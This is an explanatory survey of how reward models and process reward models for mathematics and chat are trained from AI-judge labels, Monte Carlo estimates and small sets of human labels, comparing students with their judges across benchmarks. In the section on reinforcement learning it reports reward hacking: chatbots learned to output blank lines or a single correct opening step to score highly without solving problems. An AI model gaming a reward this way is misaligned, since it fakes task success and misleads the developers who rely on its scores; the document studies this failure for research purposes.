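In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) split each solution into steps at its blank lines and needed a label for each step, correct or wrong. People labeled the steps in the PRM800K collection, but that work is slow and expensive, so the team compared two automatic sources of labels.

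One signal came from a judge, the general-purpose chatbot Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. It was prompted to go through the steps in order, redo the reasoning or calculation in each, and stop at the first error.

The other was Monte Carlo estimation, which works only for problems with a known answer. A language model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the label depends on how often it reaches the known answer. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations per step. Their "hard" label counts a step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the answer, and their "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach it.

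Here is an invented example. Ana has three boxes of 12 eggs, breaks 4 eggs and sells half of the rest, so she sells 16. A chatbot's solution gets the subtraction wrong:

| Step of the solution | Judge | Continuations that reach 16 | Monte Carlo hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three boxes hold 3 × 12 = 36 eggs. | correct | 8 of 8 | correct |
| 2. After 4 break, 36 − 4 = 30 are left. | wrong | 1 of 8 | correct |
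| 3. Half of 30 is 15, so she sells 15. | not examined | 0 of 8 | wrong |

The judge redoes the subtraction, gets 32 and marks step 2 as the first error. Seven of the eight continuations carry on from 30 and end at 15, but one rechecks the subtraction and reaches 16. Because of that one success, Monte Carlo estimation labels step 2 correct and places the first error at step 3.

Monte Carlo labels can also be too harsh. If a problem is so hard that all eight continuations fail, the method labels even a correct first step "wrong". It measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, which depends on both the step and the model that writes the continuations. Requiring more than one success out of eight made the students worse, probably because it mislabels even more correct steps in hard problems.

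### What students learned from each kind of label

All the 7-billion-parameter students in this table started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a chatbot trained for mathematics. The last two columns show average accuracy across ProcessBench's four problem sets. On a solution that contains an error, a model is right only if it identifies the first incorrect step.

| Model | Average F1 | Solutions with an error | Solutions without |
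|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) | 61.2 | 46% | 93% |
| 7B student, 860,000 samples with judge labels | 46.5 | 31% | 97% |
| 7B student, the same samples with Monte Carlo labels | 40.1 | 31% | 65% |
| 7B student, 264,000 samples with human labels | 56.5 | 42% | 90% |
| Released 7B student | 73.5 | 63% | 89% |
| Released 72B student | 78.3 | 71% | 87% |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 87.9 | 82% | 95% |

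The student trained on the judge's labels scored almost 15 points below the judge because it missed more errors. Part of the reason may be that the judge writes out a check of each step, while the student has to score each step in one pass. The labels also encourage leniency, because whenever the judge misses an error entirely in the training data, it labels a wrong step as correct. On ProcessBench, the judge fails to locate the first error in more than half of the flawed solutions.

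The student trained on Monte Carlo labels is instead weak on hard problems. On grade-school problems it scored 74.0, close to the judge's 76.2, but on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it scored 19.4 and accepted only 41% of the flawless solutions. This would happen if the continuations often failed on hard problems, so that sound steps were labelled "wrong". A student can recognise a hard problem, so it learns to reject sound steps there, and more labels of the same kind don't correct this. The team also trained a student on the full collection, made from about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each. It scored 40.2, about the same as with 860,000 samples.

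Human labels worked best of the three sources, with less than a third as many samples. They all came from one set of problems, MATH, yet the student trained on them also did better than the others on the harder competition problems. That student still scored almost five points below the judge, so human labels were not enough for a 7-billion-parameter student to match the judge at this scale. This makes the released student's score more surprising.

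### What the agreement filter contributed

Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the judge's labels and the Monte Carlo labels had the first error at the same step, or if neither included an error. This filter would discard the solution in the example about eggs.

Keeping only the solutions on which the judge and Monte Carlo estimation agree can make the labels more accurate. Suppose the judge gives the right verdict on 70% of solutions and Monte Carlo estimation on 50%, and that each, when wrong, picks at random from the same five wrong verdicts. Both are right on 35% of solutions, and they choose the same wrong verdict on 3% (0.3 × 0.5 × 1/5). The filter then keeps 38% of solutions, and 92% of these have the right label. This depends on the two sources making different mistakes. The table suggests that they often do, since the judge's student tends to miss errors and the Monte Carlo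 student tends to flag errors that aren't there.

The real filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. The student trained on the kept samples did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on Monte Carlo labels, but it only matched the student trained on the judge's labels for all 860,000. The second signal let the developers reach the same accuracy with fewer samples, but the student was still much less accurate than the judge.

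The released models differ in more than the filter. The team built 3 million samples, and the filter kept 1.5 million, more than four times as many as in the smaller experiment. Qwen2-Math-Instruct models wrote all the solutions in the smaller experiment, but the newer Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models also wrote some of those in the large collection. The released 72B student is about ten times the size of the student in the experiments, though it scores only 4.8 points higher than the 7B student.

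Filtering the 3 million samples improved students trained with either hard or soft labels, so the filter clearly beats Monte Carlo estimation alone. The comparison lacks a student trained on the judge's labels for all 3 million samples, so the 27-point gap between 46.5 and 73.5 could come from agreement between the two sources, from the larger and more varied collection, or from both. Quantity alone is an unlikely explanation, because quadrupling a preference dataset usually adds a few points of accuracy, and the Monte Carlo labels gained nothing from a larger collection.

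Part of the released 7B student's 12.3-point lead arises because F1 penalizes a gap between accuracy on sound solutions and accuracy on flawed ones. The judge rarely rejects a sound solution but finds fewer than half of the errors. The plain average of the two accuracies is about 76% for the 7B student, 79% for the 72B student and 70% for the judge. The students' leads of six and nine points are still too large to be chance on 3,400 solutions. A stricter prompt might have helped the judge find more errors, while causing some false alarms.

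Starting from a stronger model does not alone explain the result either. The team built the 72B student from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which scored only 45.5 when prompted as a judge, and training on the filtered labels added 33 points. The team does not report a prompted score for the 7B model.

### Right answers that contain a wrong step

A known answer is a poor check on solutions that reach the right answer despite a flawed step. At least one of the eight continuations from that step will usually reach the right answer too, so the Monte Carlo label will be "correct". If the judge notices the flaw, the two labels disagree and the filter discards the solution; otherwise the solution stays in the training data, labelled as flawless. The released students must therefore have been trained on few solutions with right answers in which a flawed step was labelled as an error.

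ProcessBench has 521 solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The released 7B student found the first wrong step in 54% of them and the 72B student in 58%, averaged over the four problem sets. The student trained on human labels found it in 38%, and one trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of Monte Carlo labels, found it in 4%. Apparently the released students learned to recognise wrong steps from solutions with wrong answers, and could then recognise them in solutions with right answers.

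The label sources rank differently when students are tested only on picking the best of eight solutions, where a pick counts as good if its final answer is right. Students trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9%, those trained on the judge's labels 65.3%, and those trained on human labels 64.9%. None of them beat taking the most common answer among the eight, which was right 66.2% of the time. A student gets no credit in this test for objecting to flawed reasoning, and loses points if it rejects a solution whose answer happens to be right.

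The released 7B student also beat its judge, by one or two points. It picked a right answer 67.6% of the time, while the judge did so 65.5% of the time when it checked each solution step by step and 66.6% when it compared solutions in a knockout tournament. When the solutions came from a 72-billion-parameter model, the 7B student scored 69.9%, ahead of the judge's 69.0% but behind choosing the most common answer, which scored 70.2%.

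OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, far above every student. The open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, slightly below the 7B student. So the students surpassed the judge that labelled their data, but not the best judge available. These comparisons date from 2025, and stronger reasoning models have appeared since.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

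Most requests to a chatbot have no known answer to check against, so the second signal is usually a small set of human labels. Simply adding these to the judge's labels helps little, as an invented example shows.

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 pairs of a kind in which the shorter response is usually better, but the judge prefers the shorter response in only 30% of them. People label another 100 such pairs and prefer the shorter response in 75. In the pooled data the shorter response is preferred in 3,075 of 10,100 pairs, or 30.4%, so the student still learns to prefer the longer one.

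Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the judge's bias and then subtract it. The judge also labels the 100 pairs that people labelled. The corrected loss is:

corrected loss = loss on the 10,000 pairs with the judge's labels − (loss on the 100 pairs with the judge's labels − loss on the 100 pairs with human labels)

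If the judge chooses the shorter response in 32 of the 100 pairs, its estimated bias is 32% − 75% = −43 points. With the usual reward model loss, subtracting this bias has the same effect as changing the judge's 30% to 73%, and the reward model learns the right preference. The method also reweights the human-labelled pairs if their responses came from different chatbots than those in the other pairs. Xia and colleagues used it to train chatbots directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and report results close to those from training on human labels for every pair.

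The weak point is the measurement of the bias, which rests on only 100 pairs. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work out how much of the bias a developer should remove. Let n be the number of human labels, B the judge's bias, and S the part of the variation in the human labels that the judge's verdicts on the same pairs don't predict. If judge labels are unlimited, the error is smallest when training removes this share of the bias:

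a = B² / (B² + S/n)

The formula describes the training gradient, which is the direction and size of each update to the student. For a single kind of pair, B is the difference between the judge's and people's shares, which is 0.45 in the example. S is 0.19 if the judge's verdicts within this kind of pair are unrelated to people's. With 100 human labels, a is 0.99, so the developer should remove nearly all the bias. If the bias were only five points, a would be 0.57, because 100 labels measure such a small bias too imprecisely to justify the full correction.

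Unless the judge predicts people's labels perfectly, removing its bias completely leaves variance in the update that more judge labels cannot reduce. With n human labels, this variance is at least S/n, where S is the variance of the human labels times (1 − ρ²) and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and people's. At a correlation of 0.6, full correction can make 1,000 human labels as useful as about 1,560, and at 0.9 as useful as about 5,300, however many labels the judge adds. Frankel and colleagues therefore let the training algorithm leave some of the bias in place and adjust the amount as training proceeds. When they set the judge's bias to zero, the best reward models learned almost entirely from its labels. When the bias was large, the best mixture lay between the judge's labels and the full correction.

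### CheemsPreference: a reward model as the filter

Developers of large reward models have mostly used human labels in a simpler way, to decide which of the judge's labels to keep. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) did this for Chinese. Annotators labelled about 38,000 pairs of chatbot responses, and GPT-4o labelled about 332,000 by comparing every two responses to the same prompt. The team trained a reward model on the human labels and kept a GPT-4o label only if that model also gave the preferred response the higher score.

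The filter also removes contradictions. GPT-4o sometimes preferred response A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model gives each response one score, so verdicts that agree with those scores can never form such a circle. The team also balanced the data so that the longer response won as often as the shorter one.

The students started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was also the judge in the Qwen team's work. Wen and colleagues tested them on CheemsBench, which has about 17,600 human-labeled Chinese pairs. The first column below gives the average accuracy on the benchmark's two halves, one with prompts from public datasets and the other with instructions from real users.

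| Model | CheemsBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 68–70% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 70.6% | not given |
| Student on GPT-4o's labels | 76.1% | 82.2% |
| Student on GPT-4o's labels, filtered and balanced | 83.2% | 91.7% |
| Student on human labels | 83.8% | 89.7% |
| Student on both | 84.5% | 91.9% |

The range for GPT-4o reflects two tables in the paper that give different scores for it. With either score, the student trained on GPT-4o's labels alone beat GPT-4o by at least six points on CheemsBench. On RewardBench, the student scored 2.4 points lower than GPT-4o. GPT-4o probably made many random errors because the labelling prompt asked for a verdict without reasoning, and the student may have averaged out some of them. But the student's underlying model was already slightly more accurate than GPT-4o on the Chinese pairs before training, so part of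 the lead came from the student's own knowledge. GPT-4o may also have lost points for ties, which the labelling prompt allowed.

Filtering added about seven points on CheemsBench. Balancing the lengths alone added about two points, but doing so after filtering added almost nothing, presumably because the human-trained reward model had already rejected many verdicts that favoured longer responses.

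As expected, the filtered student did not score higher than the human-trained reward model used for filtering, which scored 83.8%. The filter keeps only verdicts that match that model's, so nothing in the student's training data contradicts it. But the student can learn from about eight times as many prompts, which seems to help on unfamiliar material. On RewardBench, which is in English, it beat the human-trained reward model by two points.

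Adding the filtered GPT-4o labels to the human ones raised the score on CheemsBench by only 0.7 points, so the human labels account for nearly all of the final student's lead over GPT-4o on that test. This result may overstate the value of the human labels, because the annotators of the training pairs followed the same procedure as those who labelled CheemsBench, and a student can learn habits that both sets of labels reflect. RewardBench doesn't have this problem, and the student trained on human labels still beat GPT-4o by five points there. Wen and colleagues ran each experiment once.

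### Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels as examples for the judges

The largest project of this kind, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), started from 40 million public preference pairs, most of which contained responses from language models. It used human labels both to guide a panel of judges and to filter the panel's work. The Chinese company Skywork AI then trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the resulting 26 million pairs.

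The work began with eight rounds of labelling on about one million pairs. In each round, annotators labelled some pairs by a strict protocol, and the team tested its current reward model on these gold labels. For each gold pair, the team then searched the unlabelled data for similar pairs, retrieving more of them when the reward model had done worse on the gold pair. If the model gave the correct response a 70% chance of winning, the search returned three pairs (8 × (1 − 0.7) = 2.4, rounded up). If the model preferred the wrong response, the search returned the maximum of eight.

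The panel, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models, then labelled the new pairs. Its prompt included up to eight similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The team merged each judge's repeated answers, then merged the verdicts across judges.

The process was automated for the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair kept its original label if that label matched the current reward model's prediction, and otherwise the panel decided. A second reward model, trained only on the human labels, provided a further check.

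In a test on a sample of the data, Liu and colleagues compared human-guided curation with curation by the judges alone, starting from the same reward model:

- Letting the panel filter the new pairs without human examples raised the average score across the benchmarks by 0.1 points, which could be chance.
- Letting people filter them raised it by 2.3 points, the largest gain.
- Giving the panel similar human-labelled pairs as examples added 0.9 points to what the panel achieved without them.

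The sample covers only the first of the eight rounds, because repeating the whole process for each variant would have taken too long. The small gains are therefore weak evidence about the finished dataset. In a separate experiment on an early version of the data, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels did not improve on the starting model, while the score kept rising as the team added curated pairs.

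Human labels weren't automatically better than the judges' either. In another comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score was 72.1 when annotators also saw a language model's notes on what a good answer needs, and 74.2 when they could use search engines and chatbots to check facts. The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the first gain is too small to count. The human labels helped mainly because the annotators had information the judges lacked.

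Liu and colleagues also measured how often each method matched the gold labels, separately for objective pairs, such as those on facts or mathematics, and for subjective ones.

| Agreement with the gold labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Judges with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| Judges with human curation and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

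These figures probably favour the guided judges. The examples in their prompt come from the same gold set they are tested on, so a judge may have seen the label of a nearly identical pair. The annotators also used chatbots to make the gold labels, which puts people working without them at a disadvantage.

### Which judge did the Skywork students beat?

The team scored two of its judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same benchmarks as the students.

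| Accuracy | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6B student (Qwen3) | 8B student (Qwen3) | 8B student (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human votes | 67.7% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 70.6% | 77.3% |
| PPE, verified answers | 67.1% | 69.2% | 68.3% | 75.1% | 83.4% |
| RM-Bench | 73.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 82.6% | 92.8% |
| Average of seven tests | 70.4% | 70.8% | 70.9% | 79.3% | 85.8% |

Even the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, matched both judges on average. The Llama student's scores deserve some doubt because Land and Bikel suspected that this reward model had seen test items in training. Liu and colleagues removed pairs whose text overlapped with the benchmarks and found no contamination in a second, stricter check. That check would not show whether a developer had chosen among versions of the data by their benchmark scores.

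The Llama student's lead over the other students is also odd. Going from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the average by 1.5 points in the Qwen3 family, while going from 3 to 8 billion raised it by 8.7 points in the Llama family. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student is safer evidence, and it still beat GPT-4o by 2.9 points on the human votes and by 8 points on the verified answers.

But the training labels came from a panel, not from GPT-4o with an ordinary prompt. The panel's prompts included human-labelled examples, and in the later stages it also had stronger members, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to a search engine. Liu and colleagues did not run this panel on the benchmarks, so nobody knows whether the students surpassed the judge that labelled their data. The agreement figures above suggest that the panel was much more accurate than its members were alone. On JudgeBench, which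 tests objective correctness, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest effort setting, more than any of the students.

The human labels also let the team correct wrong labels instead of only discarding them. An experimental version of the Llama student trained on the 26 million curated pairs plus some of the 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and its average rose from 85.8% to 88.6%. Liu and colleagues did not examine the reversed pairs in detail, and the doubts about the Llama student's benchmark scores also apply to this version.

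## Judge and student built from the same model

When one of the students above beat its judge, the gain in accuracy could have come from human labels, known answers or a stronger starting model. Two projects used none of these. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, EPFL, 2026) describes a process reward model built from the same network that served as its judge. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, Meta, 2024) describes a similar approach for a judge of chatbot answers. Both students scored well above the model they started from. But the EPFL student beat only a judge that had to answer without reasoning, and the Meta student gained much less on human preferences than on RewardBench.

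### Scoring a guess about where the error is

The EPFL judge was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chatbot with 14 billion parameters. It never writes a verdict. Gadetsky and colleagues put a plus sign after each step of a solution that they suppose to be right and a minus sign after the step that they suppose to be the first wrong one. They then look up the probability the model gives to each sign at its place, rescaled so that plus and minus add up to one. The score for the guess that step j is the first wrong step is:

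score(j) = ln P₁(+) + … + ln Pⱼ₋₁(+) + ln Pⱼ(−)

For the guess that the solution has no error, the score is the sum of ln P(+) over all steps.

In the solution about Ana's eggs from the previous section, the second step has the wrong result for 36 − 4. Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.95 after step 1, 0.6 after step 2 and 0.8 after step 3. The middle column below gives the probability and score of each guess.

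| Guess | Solution judged alone | Judged after another marked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 is the first error | 0.05 (score −3.00) | 0.05 (−3.00) |
| Step 2 is the first error | 0.38 (−0.97) | 0.67 (−0.41) |
| Step 3 is the first error | 0.11 (−2.17) | 0.06 (−2.86) |
| No error | 0.46 (−0.79) | 0.23 (−1.48) |

When judged alone, the solution is wrongly labeled flawless. For the right-hand column, suppose the text begins with a different solution in which a minus sign follows a similar subtraction error. This example raises the probability of a minus sign after step 2 from 0.4 to 0.7, so the most likely label is now correct.

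Joint scoring extends this to about 13 solutions in one text. The model scores each solution after reading the earlier ones with their guessed signs, which may be wrong, and the joint score is the average of these scores. A set of guesses scores well when each solution's signs are the ones the model predicts from the earlier solutions and their guessed signs.

This rewards consistency, which is easiest to achieve by marking every solution the same way. After a dozen solutions marked as flawless, the model predicts that the next one will be flawless too, whatever its steps contain. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty when more than about three quarters of the solutions are marked as having either no error or an error in step 1. The penalty adds a mild assumption about the data, but changing the threshold did not significantly affect the student.

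### Training the student on the joint score

With about six steps per solution, 13 solutions allow roughly 97 billion combinations of guesses, too many to score, so the student is trained to propose good ones. It is a copy of the judge's network with a small set of trainable weights and an extra layer that outputs the probability that each step is correct. In each training round, the student reads the solutions one by one and samples a guess for each. The unchanged judge scores all the guesses jointly, and reinforcement learning makes the guesses that raised the score more likely.

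The training objective also includes a bonus for spreading out the student's guesses. With a bonus weight of 1, the student became almost certain of its guesses by update 400 of 1,000, before it had explored the alternatives. With a weight of 9, its guesses hardly moved from even. The team chose a weight of 3 by watching how certain the student became during training, a method that needs no labels.

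The training solutions came from PRM800K, a collection of human-labelled mathematics solutions, with the labels removed. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for an otherwise identical model trained on the human labels. The joint score is used only during training, and the trained student evaluates one solution at a time, like any other process reward model.

### Which way of judging did the student beat?

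On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, Gadetsky and colleagues compared the student with the same model scoring one solution at a time using the formula above. The student scored higher on all four problem sets, by 8.5 to 13.3 points.

That judge is at a disadvantage because its prompt allows only a plus or a minus sign, with no explanation. Zheng and colleagues had tested the same Qwen model with a prompt that lets it discuss each step before identifying the first wrong one. The last two columns give their results for one answer per solution and for a majority vote over eight answers.

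| F1 on ProcessBench | Judge, signs only | Student | Judge, reasoning once | Judge, reasoning, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 49.8 | 58.3 | 63.3 | 69.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 42.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 53.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 26.6 | 39.8 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Average | 37.2 | 48.4 | 50.5 | 52.2 |

The student closed most of the accuracy gap between judging without reasoning and judging with it, but it did not become more accurate than the reasoning judge. The two were equally accurate on Omni-MATH.

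F1 also overstates the student's accuracy here. On Omni-MATH, the student located 34% of the errors, compared with 27% for the judge reasoning once, but it accepted only 48% of the flawless solutions, compared with 73% for the judge. The unweighted average of the two accuracies over all four problem sets is 52% for the student, 59% for the judge reasoning once and 42% for the judge limited to signs. The student is therefore a faster but somewhat less accurate substitute for the reasoning judge, which has to write out its analysis of every solution.

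Students with a second signal do much better on this test. Two 7-billion-parameter models from the previous section, one trained on PRM800K's human labels and the other on Qwen's checked labels, averaged 56.5 and 73.5 respectively. Both started from a chatbot specialised in mathematics, which accounts for some of their advantage. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise reports a very low F1 for a process reward model trained on pseudo-labels and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench.

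### How much comes from judging jointly

The student's actual supervisor was the joint judge, but Gadetsky and colleagues give no ProcessBench score for it. It is therefore unclear whether the student became more accurate than that judge or only gained some of its accuracy.

The closest evidence comes from a forerunner of the method. In *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025), Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 for joint scoring on 13 language tasks, such as telling whether a film review is positive. They also tested a form of joint judging without training. The model first answers every question separately. It then answers each one again with some of the other questions and its earlier answers in the prompt, and repeats this second step for several rounds.

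| Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on 13 tasks | |
|---|---|
| Each question answered separately | 60.1% |
| Joint judging, no training | 79.3% |
| Student trained on the joint score | 83.1% |
| Student trained on true labels | 90.1% |

Untrained joint judging therefore accounts for about 19 of the student's 23 points. Nearly half of the remaining four come from a single task, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, on which the student scored 95.4% and untrained joint judging scored 74.2%. The student did worse than untrained joint judging on four of the 13 tasks, sometimes only slightly. If process reward models behave the same way, most of the EPFL student's lead over the signs-only judge would come from the judge seeing other solutions.

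The comparison is loose. The Llama model had no training in following instructions, so the other questions in the prompt may have mainly taught it what kind of answer the task calls for. Repeated answering also only approximately finds the answers with the highest joint score, so the true joint judge may do better than 79.3%.

The method also has a precondition, which the 2025 work states and tests. A model gains from joint judging only if correct worked examples would improve its answers. Answers can also agree with one another and still be wrong. On the task of sorting questions into six types, the student trained on the joint score reached 61.9%, while one trained on true labels reached 93.7%. The model had presumably settled on a way of sorting that differed from the official one, and the joint score could not reveal the difference.

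### Picking answers and training chatbots

Process reward models are meant to improve other models' answers, and the EPFL student looks better when tested on that. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot wrote eight solutions to each problem in three mathematics tests, and the student chose one. The student chose a correct solution 60.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for its counterpart trained on human labels. At least one of the eight solutions was correct for 69.1% of problems, so no method of choosing among them could have scored higher than that.

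Matching the twin is weak evidence, though, because this test barely separates good process reward models from poor ones. The eight published models in the comparison all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, including Math-Shepherd, which averages 31.5 on ProcessBench, and Qwen's released model, which averages 73.5.

The student helped more when a weak chatbot had many attempts. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was right 14.6% of the time with a single answer and 31.7% when it generated 256 candidates and the student guided the choice. That was 6.9 percentage points better than taking the most common answer. With larger chatbots, it was hard to do better than the most common answer.

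Gadetsky and colleagues then used the student as the reward model in reinforcement learning, and compared it with a reward based on known answers and with the otherwise identical model trained on human labels.

| Average accuracy on three mathematics tests | Reward from known answers | Reward from the student | Reward from the human-labelled twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2% | 47.3% | 45.8% |
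| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6% | 54.3% | training collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | 48.6% | training collapsed |

Even the scores the table does give for the twin come from the last version of the chatbot saved before training went wrong, as does the student's score with Qwen2.5-7B. In both cases the chatbot had learned to score well without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Chatbots trained on the twin's rewards learned to output only blank lines, which the twin scored at about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the student's rewards, learned to write one correct opening step and stop, which earned up to 0.99. The two Qwen2.5-Math chatbots finished training on the student's rewards without this failure.

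To find out why the two failed differently, the team used ordinary supervised training to build another process reward model from step labels that the student had produced. A chatbot trained with this model learned to put a complete solution into a single long step, rather than to write blank answers. The labels therefore seem to pass on the type of weakness, whatever training method a developer uses.

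### Making the worse answer on purpose

In the Meta project, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues got their labels by making one of two answers worse on purpose, instead of asking the judge which was better. They began with 20,582 instructions that needed reasoning, taken from conversations between people and ChatGPT. The open model Mixtral 8x22B answered each instruction normally, then wrote a second instruction, closely related to the original but different in meaning, and a good answer to that one.

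If the original instruction is "Explain in two sentences why the sky is blue", the altered one might be "Explain in two sentences why sunsets are red". The answer about sunsets is fluent, accurate and the right length, but it doesn't answer the original question, so it is known to be the worse answer in the pair without a judge's label. When the model was instead asked directly for a bad answer, a student trained on the resulting pairs reached 80.7% on RewardBench after one round, about three points less than with altered instructions, perhaps because openly bad answers are too easy to spot.

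The student, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, has to write an explanation and then a verdict, so it needs explanations to learn from. For each pair, the current model wrote 15 judgments. The team kept one at random from those that picked the constructed winner, and dropped the pair if there were none. They then fine-tuned Llama on the kept judgments and used the improved model to write new ones. They repeated this cycle five times, fine-tuning the original Llama each time.

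Constructed labels can be wrong. The altered instruction may be so close to the original that its answer fits both, or the normal answer to a hard question may contain a mistake. The filter removes few of these cases and mainly selects which explanations the student learns from. If a label is wrong and the model agrees with it in only 10% of its judgments, the chance that at least one of 15 judgments agrees with it is still 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵). When one does, the pair enters the training data with a faulty argument attached.

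The main experiment also relied on another model, Mixtral, which wrote all the answers and the first round of judgments. When Llama-3-70B did both, the student scored 81.4% after one round instead of 83.9%, still six points above Llama's initial 75.4%.

### Where Llama-3-70B improved

| Accuracy on RewardBench | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 97.6% | 58.9% | 69.2% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
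| After one round | 98.3% | 69.0% | 85.7% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| After five rounds | 96.6% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 81.0% | 88.3% |
| Trained on human labels, four rounds | 94.1% | 77.2% | 91.6% | 85.1% | 87.0% |

Almost the whole gain comes from the hard chat and safety sections. The student improved on hard chat because its training pairs were made in nearly the same way as the largest group of misleading pairs in that section. It learned a real skill, checking whether an answer follows the instruction, but RewardBench happens to give that skill a lot of weight.

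The gain on safety is harder to explain, because none of the training pairs were chosen for safety. Students trained on mathematics pairs and on code pairs also improved on safety, by 10 and 16 points respectively. Practice in writing a judgment and committing to a verdict may have been enough to bring out knowledge the prompted model already had.

Reasoning improved least, although every training instruction came from that category. Human labels from the HelpSteer2 dataset improved it more, to 86.7% after one round, compared with 82.6% for the constructed pairs. The constructed pairs rely on answers to the wrong question, which seldom teach a judge to find mistakes in answers to the right one.

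The gains were smaller on tests of what people prefer. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench, a two-turn conversation test, rose from 77.8% to 79.0% after the first round and was 78.9% after the fifth. Accuracy on HelpSteer2's human-rated validation pairs rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The order of the answers still affected the final model, which was right on 91.1% of RewardBench pairs when the better answer came second and 85.5% when it came first.

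### Successors, and the votes that did not move

Two later projects at Meta reused the constructed pairs and changed how the judge learns from them. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called EvalPlanner, which plans how to judge answers to an instruction before seeing either answer, then carries out the plan. For each pair they sampled five plans and eight executions of each plan, and trained the model to prefer the executions that reached the constructed winner over those that did not.

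*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced this with reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning and verdict for both orders of a pair, and the reward depends mainly on whether the verdict is right. The paper also tested a reward given only if both verdicts are right, to discourage favouring one position.

Both projects added several thousand mathematics pairs in which the rejected solution has the wrong final answer. These labels come from known answers, so the newer judges had a second training signal that the Self-Taught Evaluator lacked. All three models in this table are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

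| Accuracy | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE, verified answers | PPE, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 85.4% | 69.5% | 48.6% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| EvalPlanner | 93.8% | 82.1% | 56.6% | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| J1 | 93.3% | 82.7% | 60.0% | 72.9% | 66.3% |

On four tests, the trained judges score 4.5 to 13 points higher than the model they came from. Whitehouse and colleagues chose between versions of J1 by their RewardBench scores, so that column is slightly too favourable, but this can't explain the gains on the other tests. The gain on verified answers is largest in mathematics, from 73.1% to 86.0%. It is five to seven points in science, code and instruction-following, where J1 had no known answers to learn from.

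On about 10,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, however, J1 gained 0.4 points and EvalPlanner lost 0.3, differences small enough to be due to chance. Higher scores are possible. The much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.0% in the same comparison, and a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human-guided labels, had reached 70.6% on this kind of vote. Training on the constructed pairs probably doesn't teach the models what these votes depend on, because one answer in each pair is off the subject or wrong, while voters often choose between two relevant, correct answers that differ in tone or detail.

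Models that judge answers about images show a similar unevenness. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads images and text. For descriptive questions, the model altered details in one of its own answers, for example by changing a busy downtown to a quiet suburb. For short-answer questions, it answered repeatedly, and the most common answer became the winner if at least five responses agreed.

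After four rounds, accuracy on VL-RewardBench had risen from 38.3% to 53.8%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 53.6%. On the larger Multimodal RewardBench, it rose only from 49.9% to 53.9%, far below Claude's 72.1%. Accuracy on that test's safety pairs rose from 31.7% to 32.9%. The VL-RewardBench score fell by more than three points between the second and third rounds. Lin and colleagues stopped when scores on the two benchmarks levelled off, so benchmark scores helped determine which version was final.

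When the model's usual answer is wrong, a majority vote turns that systematic error into a training label. Altering a detail in an answer avoids this problem because the altered detail is wrong even if the model can't detect it, although the unaltered answer may also contain errors.

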